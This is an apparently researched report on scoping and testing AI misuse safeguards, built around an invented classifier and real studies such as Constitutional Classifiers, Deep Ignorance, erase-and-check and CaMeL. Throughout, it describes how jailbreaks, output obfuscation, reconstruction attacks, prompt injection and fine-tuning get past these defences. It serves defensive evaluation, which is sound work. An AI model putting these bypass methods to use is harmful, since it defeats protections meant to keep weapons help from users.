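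How the statement defines the attacker's goal can change the result enormously. Suppose a filter has a 20% chance of letting each of ten questions through, independently of the others. An attacker who wants any one answer succeeds 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while one who needs at least eight succeeds about 0.008% of the time. Real successes aren't independent, since a universal jailbreak that works on one question tends to work on the rest, so the second attacker would do much better in practice. For biological weapons, reliable help over many steps seems closer to the real danger. For a simple bomb, one good answer may be enough, in which case the statement should count one answer as a success.

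An attacker's access can range from a chat window, through an API (a direct programming interface) and the classifier's scores, to the model's weights and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Wang, Knight and colleagues argue that anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune, and that a few steps of fine-tuning are generally enough to break a model's safeguards. A claim about attackers who hold the weights but never fine-tune therefore covers hardly any attackers. Developers who plan to release the model only through an API may still learn something from testing with that much access.

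For hosted models, Wang, Knight and colleagues want testers to assume a limited number of queries, because the company can patch the model or ban the user. The limit needs a number. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded much more often with a hundred attempts than with one, so claims about the same model could differ widely depending on the limit. Heron's statement gives several limits because hours suit a human attacker, but a program can send 2,000 messages in minutes. It also counts messages across all accounts, since a banned person can open another account.

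Developers easily forget to state how many conversation turns a mitigation covers. Wang, Knight and colleagues report that models trained to withstand single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. Speech adds accents, tone of voice and background noise, so a claim tested on typed text shouldn't extend to a voice mode just because the same model handles both. For agents, everything a tool returns is another input channel.

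The configuration item must specify what the claim is about. Wang, Knight and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained network), the product (the application people use) and the system (the product together with its monitoring, staff and users). Heron's claim concerns the product, so the 5% depends partly on the chatbot's own refusal training, and Heron might have contributed little to that result. Wang, Knight and colleagues advise testing safeguards separately as well as together, because two safeguards that miss the same attacks may be no better than one.

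A developer should also promise only what someone has the resources to check. Before a developer could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of attackers would succeed, 59 attackers in a row would have to fail (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). At 40 hours each, that is 2,360 hours of work. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 attackers and nearly 12,000 hours.

Heron's statement has two false-positive rates because a single overall rate would hide the effect on the people blocked most often. If one harmless conversation in a hundred is about biology, a filter that blocks 5% of those and nothing else has an overall rate of 0.05%, but a biology student would be blocked in one of every 20 biology conversations.

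The Institute recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks appear after a product's release. An expiry date forces that reassessment. Computer security has a loose precedent in a set of American security requirements for operating systems, which sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d* records as valid from October 1999 to December 2009. Ten years would be far too long for a chatbot. Heron's six-month limit is a guess, and the clause ending the claim when the product changes probably matters more.

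Each exclusion needs a reason because different reasons call for different responses. If the reason is "the product doesn't accept images", a tester can confirm it in a minute. If it is "another classifier guards the API", the reader has to consult a second document. "We don't have the resources to test it" means that nobody knows how the mitigation would do, and "we tested it and it failed" would be more useful still. The last sentence of Heron's statement makes the developer responsible for anything it forgot to exclude.

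### Threat profiles that software can read

Part of a coverage statement can be written in a form that software can read. *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on jailbreaks use incompatible threat definitions, cost assumptions and metrics. It proposes recording these often unstated assumptions in machine-readable profiles.

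The description of the attacker covers their goal, knowledge, capabilities (such as permitted queries and helper models), need to avoid detection, and budget in tokens, computing, time or money. It also covers whether the attacker interacts through a single message, a conversation, or instructions planted in other material. The description of the defender covers whether the defence aims to detect, prevent or refuse, where it is placed, whether the defender knows the attack in advance, whether the defence adapts, and how much delay, extra computation or human review it may use.

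Hong and colleagues' testing toolkit keeps its settings in structured text files (JSON or YAML), so the software can stop someone from running an attack that needs a model's weights against a model that doesn't expose them. It also counts calls to helper models against the attack's query budget, so an attack can't appear to use few queries by handing most of the work to a second model. They regard two results as directly comparable only if the components and relevant settings match.

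Heron's access and budget would be easy to record in such a file, but its definition of harm would be harder, because "practical help" needs a rubric and people to apply it. The profile's dimensions also don't include claimed performance or an expiry date. The toolkit currently supports only single-turn attacks, so it couldn't run Heron's 50-message test. A profile works best as an attachment to a statement in ordinary language.

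### Two precedents

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, calls its version of a coverage statement a security target. The security target defines what the evaluators will examine, and buyers can later use it to check what was examined. It names the exact version of the product and must leave no doubt about whether a given part or feature is included. It describes threats in terms of who attacks, what they do and what they do it to, and may add the attacker's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation.

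The rule on assumptions is worth copying. Developers may make assumptions about the product's surroundings, which the evaluators accept without testing, but never about the product's own behaviour, because that is what the evaluation tests. Under this rule, Heron's company could assume that its billing system recognises stolen credit cards, but not that Heron understands Spanish.

The comparison with Common Criteria is limited because correctness is harder to define for a classifier. An access rule either lets a user open a file or it doesn't, whereas a classifier makes errors at some rate on questions that experts may dispute. Common Criteria also has an option called exact conformance, which forbids an evaluation from going beyond the scope of the claim. This keeps evaluations comparable, but it would rule out deliberately testing a mitigation outside its coverage. Finally, the standard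 takes the developer's account of the security problem as given. Evaluators may catch an unrealistic assumption, but working out which threats matter is outside the standard's scope.

Makers of automated vehicles use a similar idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from SAE J3016, an engineering standard on driving automation. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, gives the examples of a shuttle on set urban routes and a motorway system designed only for dry conditions. Another standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, sets out a hierarchy of conditions so that different makers can describe their domains in the same terms.

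Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should also drive safely inside the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then hand control back to a driver or otherwise reach a safe state. A chatbot can do this for some of its limits. Heron's recognises a message in Polish and declines to discuss biology, but it can't tell whether the user has a laboratory or has already spent 41 hours trying. An exclusion the product can detect can have a fallback, but nothing stops users from crossing the others.

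The larger difference is that attackers can look for gaps in a filter's coverage, while the weather a vehicle meets doesn't depend on what the vehicle can handle. A vehicle that can handle 99% of the weather on its route will be within its domain most of the time. A filter that covers the languages used in 99% of the world's conversations may give little protection against an attacker who can choose one of the uncovered languages. The share of ordinary use inside the boundary is therefore a poor guide to safety.

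### Broad and narrow claims

A broad claim would be more informative to a buyer if true, but it takes a lot of work to test and is easy to refute. An obvious response is to claim less. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tried this with a single harm. The aim was a model that would never help a user make a bomb but would keep all its other abilities.

An answer counted as harmful only if it added technical detail that the user hadn't supplied, went well beyond Wikipedia, and would be enough for a middle-school pupil to build a lethal device. The researchers judged the answers themselves, and at least two of them agreed on borderline cases. The attacker had generous access and could read the instructions given to the model and any classifier, and see the probabilities of the most likely next words, but not the weights.

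None of 321 known jailbreaks worked on any safety-trained model except two versions of GPT-3.5. A developer who stopped testing there could have reported success for GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models. But when then asked an indirect, hand-written question about one type of improvised device, every safety-trained model gave dangerous help between two and ten times out of ten.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues scored the classifiers differently. For each attack, they calculated the share of harmless requests a classifier would have to refuse to catch every successful jailbreak, and they considered the classifier broken if that share exceeded 5%. All five existing classifiers withstood the known jailbreaks, but text written to mislead the classifier itself broke all of them, raising the refusal rate to at least 30%. For the classifier built on GPT-4o, the rate was 100% on this attack and at most 0.24%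 on the others they tried against it.

Their own classifier did better. In a public challenge, people found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the team used these to improve the classifier. They found no successes among the most suspicious results from thousands of automated attacks. Then one old jailbreak from the list of 321 turned out to work consistently.

One in 321 is 0.3%, which would be compatible with a claim such as "stops 99% of known jailbreaks" but refutes "never". In practice, "never" seems the fairer test here, because an attacker who finds the one jailbreak that works will keep using it. This is why Heron's statement counts successful attackers instead of successful attacks.

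The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the way the attempt failed is still informative. Wang, Hughes and colleagues narrowed the harm they defended against but let the attacker choose the wording, the framing and the part of the system to attack. Narrowing the attacker's access as well wouldn't have protected the safety-trained models, because the indirect question needed only a chat window.

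A narrow claim is still worth making, because such a claim allowed Wang, Hughes and colleagues to find out that the defences failed. A company with several products or harms to cover would do better to write several short statements, each with its own figures, than one that averages across all the products or harms.

### How statements go wrong

Vague wording is the easiest fault to find. One check is to have two people separately decide which of 20 described tests fall inside coverage. Given the statement "Heron resists determined misuse", they would probably disagree on most of them. The remedy is to replace adjectives with quantities and add each disputed case to the annex with a ruling. Names can also mislead. Common Criteria doesn't allow a developer to call a product a firewall if it is secure only when everyone who connects through it is benign. Similarly, a "biological-weapons classifier"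 that covers five agents needs a narrower name.

Some boundaries are copied from the training data. A statement may have been copied this way if it lists attack families ("covers role-play, encoding and translation") instead of describing attackers, particularly if the same families make up the training set. Wang, Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 3,725 attacks from HarmBench, in three versions. All three withstood the known jailbreaks and automated attacks that resembled them, but against the indirect question they failed one, five and six times out of ten. A statement limited to attacks like those in training could have been true of all three models while leaving out an attack that anyone could type. To avoid this, someone who hasn't seen the training data should write the boundary, starting from the product and its likely attackers. Comparing the boundary with the training set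 afterwards shows which parts of the claim most need testing.

Exclusions can also contain the most likely attacks. In October 2002, Windows 2000 passed a Common Criteria evaluation at assurance level 4. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) expected customers to use it in "a relatively benign environment", with trustworthy administrators, controlled premises and a network entirely under one management. The report acknowledged that ordinary users might try to bypass the controls. But the requirements behind the certificate, as quoted in METU's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course page, assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and only inadvertent or casual attempts at a breach.

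These conditions therefore excluded computers open to attack by strangers over the internet, though many buyers were presumably worried about such attacks. The conditions were in public documents, but a buyer who saw only "level 4" wouldn't have known about them.

The company can notice this by asking, for each exclusion, how much time and money an attacker would need to move there. Setting up a laboratory team is expensive. Switching from the chatbot that Heron guards to the developer API takes a few minutes and a credit card, so that exclusion is acceptable only because another classifier, with its own coverage statement, guards the API. Without that classifier, the company should extend Heron to the API or close the API. If it can do neither, it should state the exclusion in the same sentence as the 5%, wherever it publishes that figure.

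The most damaging fault is redrawing the boundary after testing, because it can make a mitigation look good by luck alone. Suppose testers try 20 attack families, 20 times each, and every family has a true success rate of 5%. The chance that a family shows no successes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so on average about seven of the 20 families will show none. A developer who excludes the other 13 can report a 0% attack success rate when the true rate is 5%.

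Outsiders may suspect that a developer added an exclusion to excuse a failure, because it closely matches a successful attack or has no other justification, but this is hard to prove without a dated earlier version of the statement. Developers should therefore fix the statement before testing begins and give a copy to someone outside the company. If the text is confidential, they can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone alters the document.

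A boundary can still move. York's guidance says that if a maker can't show a vehicle to be safe in the defined conditions, it may have to restrict those conditions further. Similarly, a company that learns that Heron is weak in Spanish should stop claiming that it covers Spanish. The company should make this change in a version 2 of the statement that gives the failed test as the reason, keep version 1 and its results on record, and test version 2 with new attacks, since the old ones helped set its boundary.

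## Boundaries set by rules, by attacker budget and by proof

Heron is invented, but several real mitigations also have stated boundaries. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers rely on written rules about content. A project that filtered dangerous biology out of its models' training data states how much fine-tuning those models withstand. Erase-and-check and CaMeL have mathematical proofs that cover precisely defined sets of attacks.

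### Written rules: Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two safeguard classifiers that Anthropic built around its Claude models. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the model's answer as it is written and can stop it at any point.

The classifiers' training data starts from a "constitution", a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones. In the chemical-weapons version, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes high-school chemistry and the safe storage of household products. A model without safety training writes requests on all these topics and then answers to them. Software translates and paraphrases the results and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifiers train on each topic in many forms. To cover a new danger, developers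 edit the lists and generate new data.

Adding the data from the harmless list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises ordinary chemistry can be stricter about the rest. The list also shows most clearly where coverage ends, because it includes requests to plan a school shooting or create ransomware, which the chemical-weapons classifiers are meant to let through. Claude's own safety training presumably has to handle those requests, but someone who had heard only that Claude had a new jailbreak defence could easily assume that the classifiers blocked them.

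Sharma and colleagues limit their main claim to universal jailbreaks in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains. They worry about a non-expert attempting a long technical process, who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one and so needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step.

A simple model in their appendix shows why this matters. Suppose each step works 95% of the time with an unguarded model's help. With the classifiers in place, an attacker as good as their best tester gets full answers for 60% of the steps. Answers for the other 40% have half the detail, and those steps work half the time. The chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. The chance of completing 50 steps falls by a factor of (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000.

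The model assumes that one failed step ends the attempt, whereas a real attacker could try again or ask what went wrong. The claim also depends heavily on the length of the process. For a harm that takes a single step, the same classifiers would reduce the attacker's chance of success by only about a fifth.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the test aimed only at universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He is right about harms that need only one answer. For harms that require a long process, claiming protection only against universal jailbreaks seems reasonable if the developers also publish the partial successes, as Sharma and colleagues did.

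### What the first tests found

For the January 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 per successful report. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total (the central estimate, calibrated on participants' self-reports, is 4,720). They had to find one jailbreak that got answers to ten CBRN questions. Nobody managed all ten, even when an answer counted if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's.

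Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions. Eight or nine out of ten might meet that definition, so the result depends partly on the pass mark. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report contained more than five.

One report did seem to answer everything, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this, because the classifier had worked. That is fair for a claim about classifiers, but the error would count against a claim about a whole product, such as Heron's.

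This prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have deployed it. The paper's best-known percentages come from a later system that covered only chemical weapons. That system refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. Its classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

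The paper describes the automated attempts as held-out and mentions a subset of 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. But Anthropic's post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes 10,000 prompts that included many of the most effective known attacks, so the 95% may not come from unfamiliar attacks alone. Sharma and colleagues also chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset. If the held-out subset was part of that dataset, it influenced the tuning, though probably only slightly, since two thresholds leave little room for overfitting.

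They did avoid another common mistake by keeping only prompts that got a harmful answer from a model without safety training. In a random tenth of the prompts from the human test, that model gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers. The attacks' 0.5% success rate against both classifiers on that sample is therefore less impressive than it looks.

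The classifiers' false positives were concentrated near the boundary. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of conversations about chemistry, and they wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test and 26% in a graduate-level one. Broader coverage also produced false positives, since similar classifiers with a full CBRN constitution refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try a version focused on chemical weapons for a week. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people then got all eight answers. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline universal.

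This result is compatible with the earlier one, because if people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, there is about a 28% chance that they find none in 4,720 hours. The systems and questions were also different. An automated grader told participants in the challenge whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't know, and the company didn't patch anything during the week. On the other hand, there was no prize for the first two days, which makes the five days of resistance weaker evidence.

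The successful jailbreak was clearly inside the classifiers' coverage, but it didn't refute the developers' claim. They had already written that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak. They claimed only that finding one would take far more effort, and the challenge gave a rough idea of how much.

### The 2026 successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past the original design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by replacing chemical names with innocent words. A classifier that reads only the answer may then be unable to decode it.

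Such tricks often make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, one trick lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32% and another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. They compared it with their rebuilt version of the older design, then developed two systems that need less compute. The two-stage system sends only suspicious conversations to its larger classifier. The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a calculation on the guarded model's own activations that takes very little compute.

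Human testers again tried to get the model to answer eight CBRN questions with one jailbreak. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got it to answer at least six of them with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | Rough 95% interval | Ordinary traffic refused |
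|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0.036% |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 0.050% |

These are Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare events. An observed count of 13 is compatible with a true average between 6.9 and 22.2, and a count of 2 with one between 0.24 and 7.2. Dividing by the number of queries gives the rates in the table.

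The measured rates do not establish Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust. Its rate is about half that of the older design, but the older design's interval lies almost entirely inside the exchange classifier's. If the two were equally good and 15 vulnerabilities fell at random over all 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time. Its true rate could be anywhere from a twentieth of the older design's rate to twice that rate.

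The real uncertainty is greater because the calculation treats every query as an independent chance of success, whereas one skilled person may find several related attacks. The two systems also guarded different models. Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions occurred at similar rates, four in 695,000 queries against one in 226,000.

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their underlying rate were the same as the older design's, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. That is moderate evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps, and it fits the explanation of why the older design failed. But the organisers changed the prizes and half of the questions before testing the last two systems, so this comparison is also confounded.

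The main text reports that no single jailbreak got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail. A footnote adds that expert testers from outside the bounty programme "were nonetheless able to discover universal jailbreaks". The testers needed automated tools and substantial effort.

The footnote limits the headline to participants in the bounty programme and refutes any broader claim that the two-stage system withstands universal jailbreaks. It also means that the five vulnerabilities in the table understate what a well-equipped attacker could do. For assessing such attackers, the footnote matters more than the 569,000 queries.

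Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The paper thanks three outside groups (the UK and US government institutes for AI testing, and the non-profit FAR.AI) for attacking "various versions" of the system, but it doesn't report what they found against this one. A footnote does report that experts broke the two-stage system, so the lack of a similar footnote here is weak evidence that they didn't break the final one.

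Cunningham and colleagues compare the new architecture's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the first paper. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new architecture. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the new architecture uses about 40 times less than the exchange classifier.

### A budget: filtered training data

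Classifiers are of little use once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone running a copy can leave them out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. They listed terms typical of papers relevant to biological weapons and searched for training documents containing two or more of them. The strict version of their filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of them in the last phase of training.

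They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so they removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. The models trained with the filter scored close to chance on some versions of the test and showed no clear loss of other knowledge.

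The boundary in the headline is an amount of fine-tuning, up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biology text. Both figures describe the same attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 24,453 documents in two passes, for a total of 305 million tokens. Each step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the attack took about 9,300 steps, which the headline rounds up to 10,000.

Here, "resists" means only that a filtered model still scores below the unfiltered one after the attack, according to *Deep Ignorance*, an account by EleutherAI, the non-profit lab that led the work. The filtered models did learn from the fine-tuning but remained noticeably worse. Models protected by circuit breaking, the training defence that Nasr and colleagues also broke, returned to the unfiltered level after only a little fine-tuning. Even training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles undid that protection,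 though it had no such effect on the filtered models.

This is an improvement, but the number of steps is a poor measure of how hard the attack is. The whole run took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which many people could rent. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think good data is harder to obtain, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. A more useful boundary would describe an attacker without a large collection of expert documents. EleutherAI similarly hopes that resistance is sufficient against "data-scarce actors", and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data.

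The testing stopped at the stated amount, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would catch up after 12,000 steps or 100,000.

The researchers also tested a case outside this boundary, in which the prompt supplied the information. They wrote questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

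O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Their test can't measure how much it adds, because they asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. The test shows that a filtered model can still understand text about dangerous biology. Finding out whether a filtered model could combine several papers into a working plan would require a harder test, and probably a more capable model.

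Filtering may also work only against harms that require specific knowledge. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be abusive without the kind of special facts it needs to explain a laboratory method.

### Proof: erase-and-check

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presented an early example for language models, called erase-and-check. Attackers had by then begun to use GCG to find strings of apparent gibberish that made a model comply with a request when added to the end of it.

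Suppose a filter recognises a request as harmful but misses it when an attacker adds three tokens to the end. Erase-and-check with a limit of five tokens runs the filter six times, first on the whole prompt, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to five. Removing three tokens leaves the original request, which the filter recognises, so erase-and-check blocks the prompt.

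The argument holds for any three tokens the attacker chooses. If the attacker adds six tokens, none of the six checks runs on the original request alone. The defence might still catch the attack, but the guarantee no longer applies.

If the filter catches 92 of 100 plain harmful requests in a test, the proof guarantees that erase-and-check will catch at least those 92 when any ending up to the length limit is added. With Llama 2 as the filter and a limit of 20 tokens, Kumar and colleagues certified a little over 90% of their harmful requests.

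The guarantee doesn't cover the other requests in the set, or a reworded request that the filter doesn't recognise. An attacker needs no technical skill to get outside what the proof covers by rewording a question or putting it in a long role-play, and both are among the most common kinds of jailbreak.

Extending the guarantee to more kinds of additions quickly increases the number of checks. For a 30-token prompt and a limit of three added tokens, covering tokens added at the end takes 4 checks, covering one block added anywhere takes 88, and covering tokens scattered anywhere takes 4,526. Each check can also raise a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 4 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 88 would block 36%. Errors on nearly identical texts tend to coincide, so the real increase would be smaller. Kumar and colleagues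 proposed faster versions that skip most of the checks, but these lose the guarantee.

### Proof: CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, the design that Nasr and colleagues left out of their re-test. CaMeL protects agents from prompt injection by limiting what malicious text can influence, rather than by trying to recognise it.

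Suppose a user asks an agent to send a file to a colleague whose address is in some shared notes. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address and sends the file. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program.

An instruction planted in the notes can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never receives the notes. The instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address, so the software records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every action. The policy might forbid sending private files to an address taken from a document that outsiders can edit, unless the user approves.

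CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change which actions the program contains, and that data goes only where the policy allows. Both guarantees hold even if the untrusted text fully controls the second model's output. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks that affect only what the user reads, so CaMeL doesn't prevent planted text from making the agent summarise an email wrongly. AgentDojo has a scenario in which the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and a successful attack there wouldn't contradict the proof. The design also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it doesn't protect someone who pastes in a malicious prompt. Some side channels remain. For example, an outsider might learn something private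 from how many times the program fetches a web page.

The policies are a larger practical worry. A policy that lets the agent email anything to anyone would satisfy the proof without protecting anyone. A very strict policy would interrupt users so often that they might start approving everything. A buyer needs to see both the theorem and the policies, and to test the software that enforces the policies.

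### A proof about what wrappers cannot do

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on a whole class of defences. A wrapper, in their sense, is a function D that rewrites a prompt before the model sees it. Another function, f, scores how unsafe the model's behaviour is for each prompt, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They prove that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

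- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts stay exactly as they are.
- Completeness: after rewriting, every prompt scores below τ.

To see why, suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. If it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 isn't below the threshold. A discontinuous wrapper can avoid this by sending every number from 0.5 upwards to 0.

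The general proof assumes that f is continuous, that at least one prompt is safe and at least one is unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't split into separate pieces. Bhatt and colleagues checked the mathematics in the proof language Lean, so the theorem is correct. Whether it applies to a chatbot depends on how well its assumptions describe one.

Real prompts are made of discrete tokens, so one prompt can't change gradually into another. Bhatt and colleagues reply, correctly, that a continuous function can always be drawn through a finite set of observed scores, but that doesn't make a real wrapper continuous. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete wrapper that preserves safe prompts must turn two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a drawback, since the wrapper is meant to replace attacks with something harmless.

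The basic theorem also guarantees a failure only at the threshold itself, and that failure is harmless if the model refuses at that point. A stronger theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if G > ℓ(K + 1). Here G is how steeply the danger score rises at the boundary, ℓ is the most the score changes per unit of distance that the wrapper moves a prompt, and K is the largest factor by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts.

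Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo by arranging prompts on a grid by how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. They built a smooth wrapper with G = 23.6 and ℓ(K + 1) = 1.77. The theorem predicted that three of the 82 filled cells would stay unsafe, and those three did, as did 65 others. But this wrapper moved prompts almost parallel to the boundary, so it was unlikely to make many of them safe. Another wrapper, which could jump up to eight steps across the same grid, left no unsafe cells.

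The paper's introduction gives classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as examples of wrappers, but its scope statement excludes classifiers that make a hard yes-or-no decision, along with output filters, safety training and changes to the system's architecture. The theorem therefore sets no limit on Constitutional Classifiers, erase-and-check or CaMeL, and it doesn't prove that prompt injection is unstoppable. It does apply to a tool that smoothly rewrites suspicious prompts while leaving every safe one untouched, so the developers of such a tool shouldn't claim that it stops every attack.

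### What each kind of boundary lets a reader check

| Boundary | What a reader can check | How it can mislead | A cheap way across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about content | Whether a topic is on the list, and whether the list suits the product | A clear list of topics can hide an unstated limit on the attacker's skill | Ask about a topic that isn't on the list, or settle for a few answers |
| An attacker's budget | Whether the testers really spent that much, and what it would cost to repeat | The unit may be cheap for the attacker, and the limit may only mark where testing stopped | Paste the missing information into the prompt |
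| A proof | Whether each assumption holds for the actual product | People remember the word "proof" and forget the assumptions | Reword the request (erase-and-check), or mislead the user instead of the agent (CaMeL) |

Rules are the easiest kind of boundary for a non-specialist to read, and the only kind here that describes the harm itself. But they don't determine how often a classifier will follow them. Measuring that takes testing, and the result depends on who the attackers are, as the footnote about expert attackers shows. Rules about content therefore need to be stated with an attacker budget, as in Heron's statement.

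A budget is useful only if it measures a resource that attackers are short of. For fine-tuning, that seems to be expert data. For a hosted chatbot, it may be accounts that the company hasn't yet banned, or the skill to build automated tools. A developer who isn't sure which resource is scarce should report several, as O'Brien and colleagues do with steps, tokens, documents and hours of computing.

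Proofs give the strongest assurance inside the boundary, because no attacker, however clever, can overturn them while their assumptions hold. But they tend to cover what is easy to define, such as a number of added tokens or the destination of an email. "Practical help with a biological weapon" has no such definition, so there is no guarantee comparable to CaMeL's for the harms that Constitutional Classifiers address. A developer could still prove something narrower about the surrounding software, such as that no text reaches the user after the classifier has flagged an answer. Such a proof would have ruled out the 128-token error in Anthropic's first test.

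## Testing whether the claim holds inside the boundary

Nobody can prove that at most 5% of attackers will get practical help from Heron's chatbot, so testers have to try to refute the claim. They should use the strongest attackers the coverage statement allows, and turn each line of the statement into a step they carry out.

| Line of Heron's statement | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Product | Attack build 4.3 with its standard system message and the threshold at 0.7. |
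| Harm | Write questions from across the list of agents, including some close to the annex's borderline rulings. |
| Attacker's goal | Score each attacker on the ten secret questions, instead of scoring each message. |
| Knowledge and access | Recruit people with biology degrees, explain to them how Heron works, and give them ordinary paid accounts. |
| Budget | Let every attacker use the full 40 hours, 2,000 messages or $500. |
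| Inputs | Assign some attackers to Spanish and some to long conversations. |
| Success criterion | Have two biologists grade the answers separately, using the rubric. |
| Claim about harmless use | Run ordinary harmless conversations, plus a separate sample about biology. |

The inputs line needs assignments because attackers might otherwise all write in English, leaving the Spanish half of the claim untested. The last line matters because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass all the others. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on whether they refuse harmful requests, including under common attack techniques, and on whether they answer harmless ones.

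### Choosing attacks and attackers

Developers should hold out whole families of attacks for testing. If they train Heron on one role-play prompt and test it on another, a good score may only show that Heron recognises role-play.

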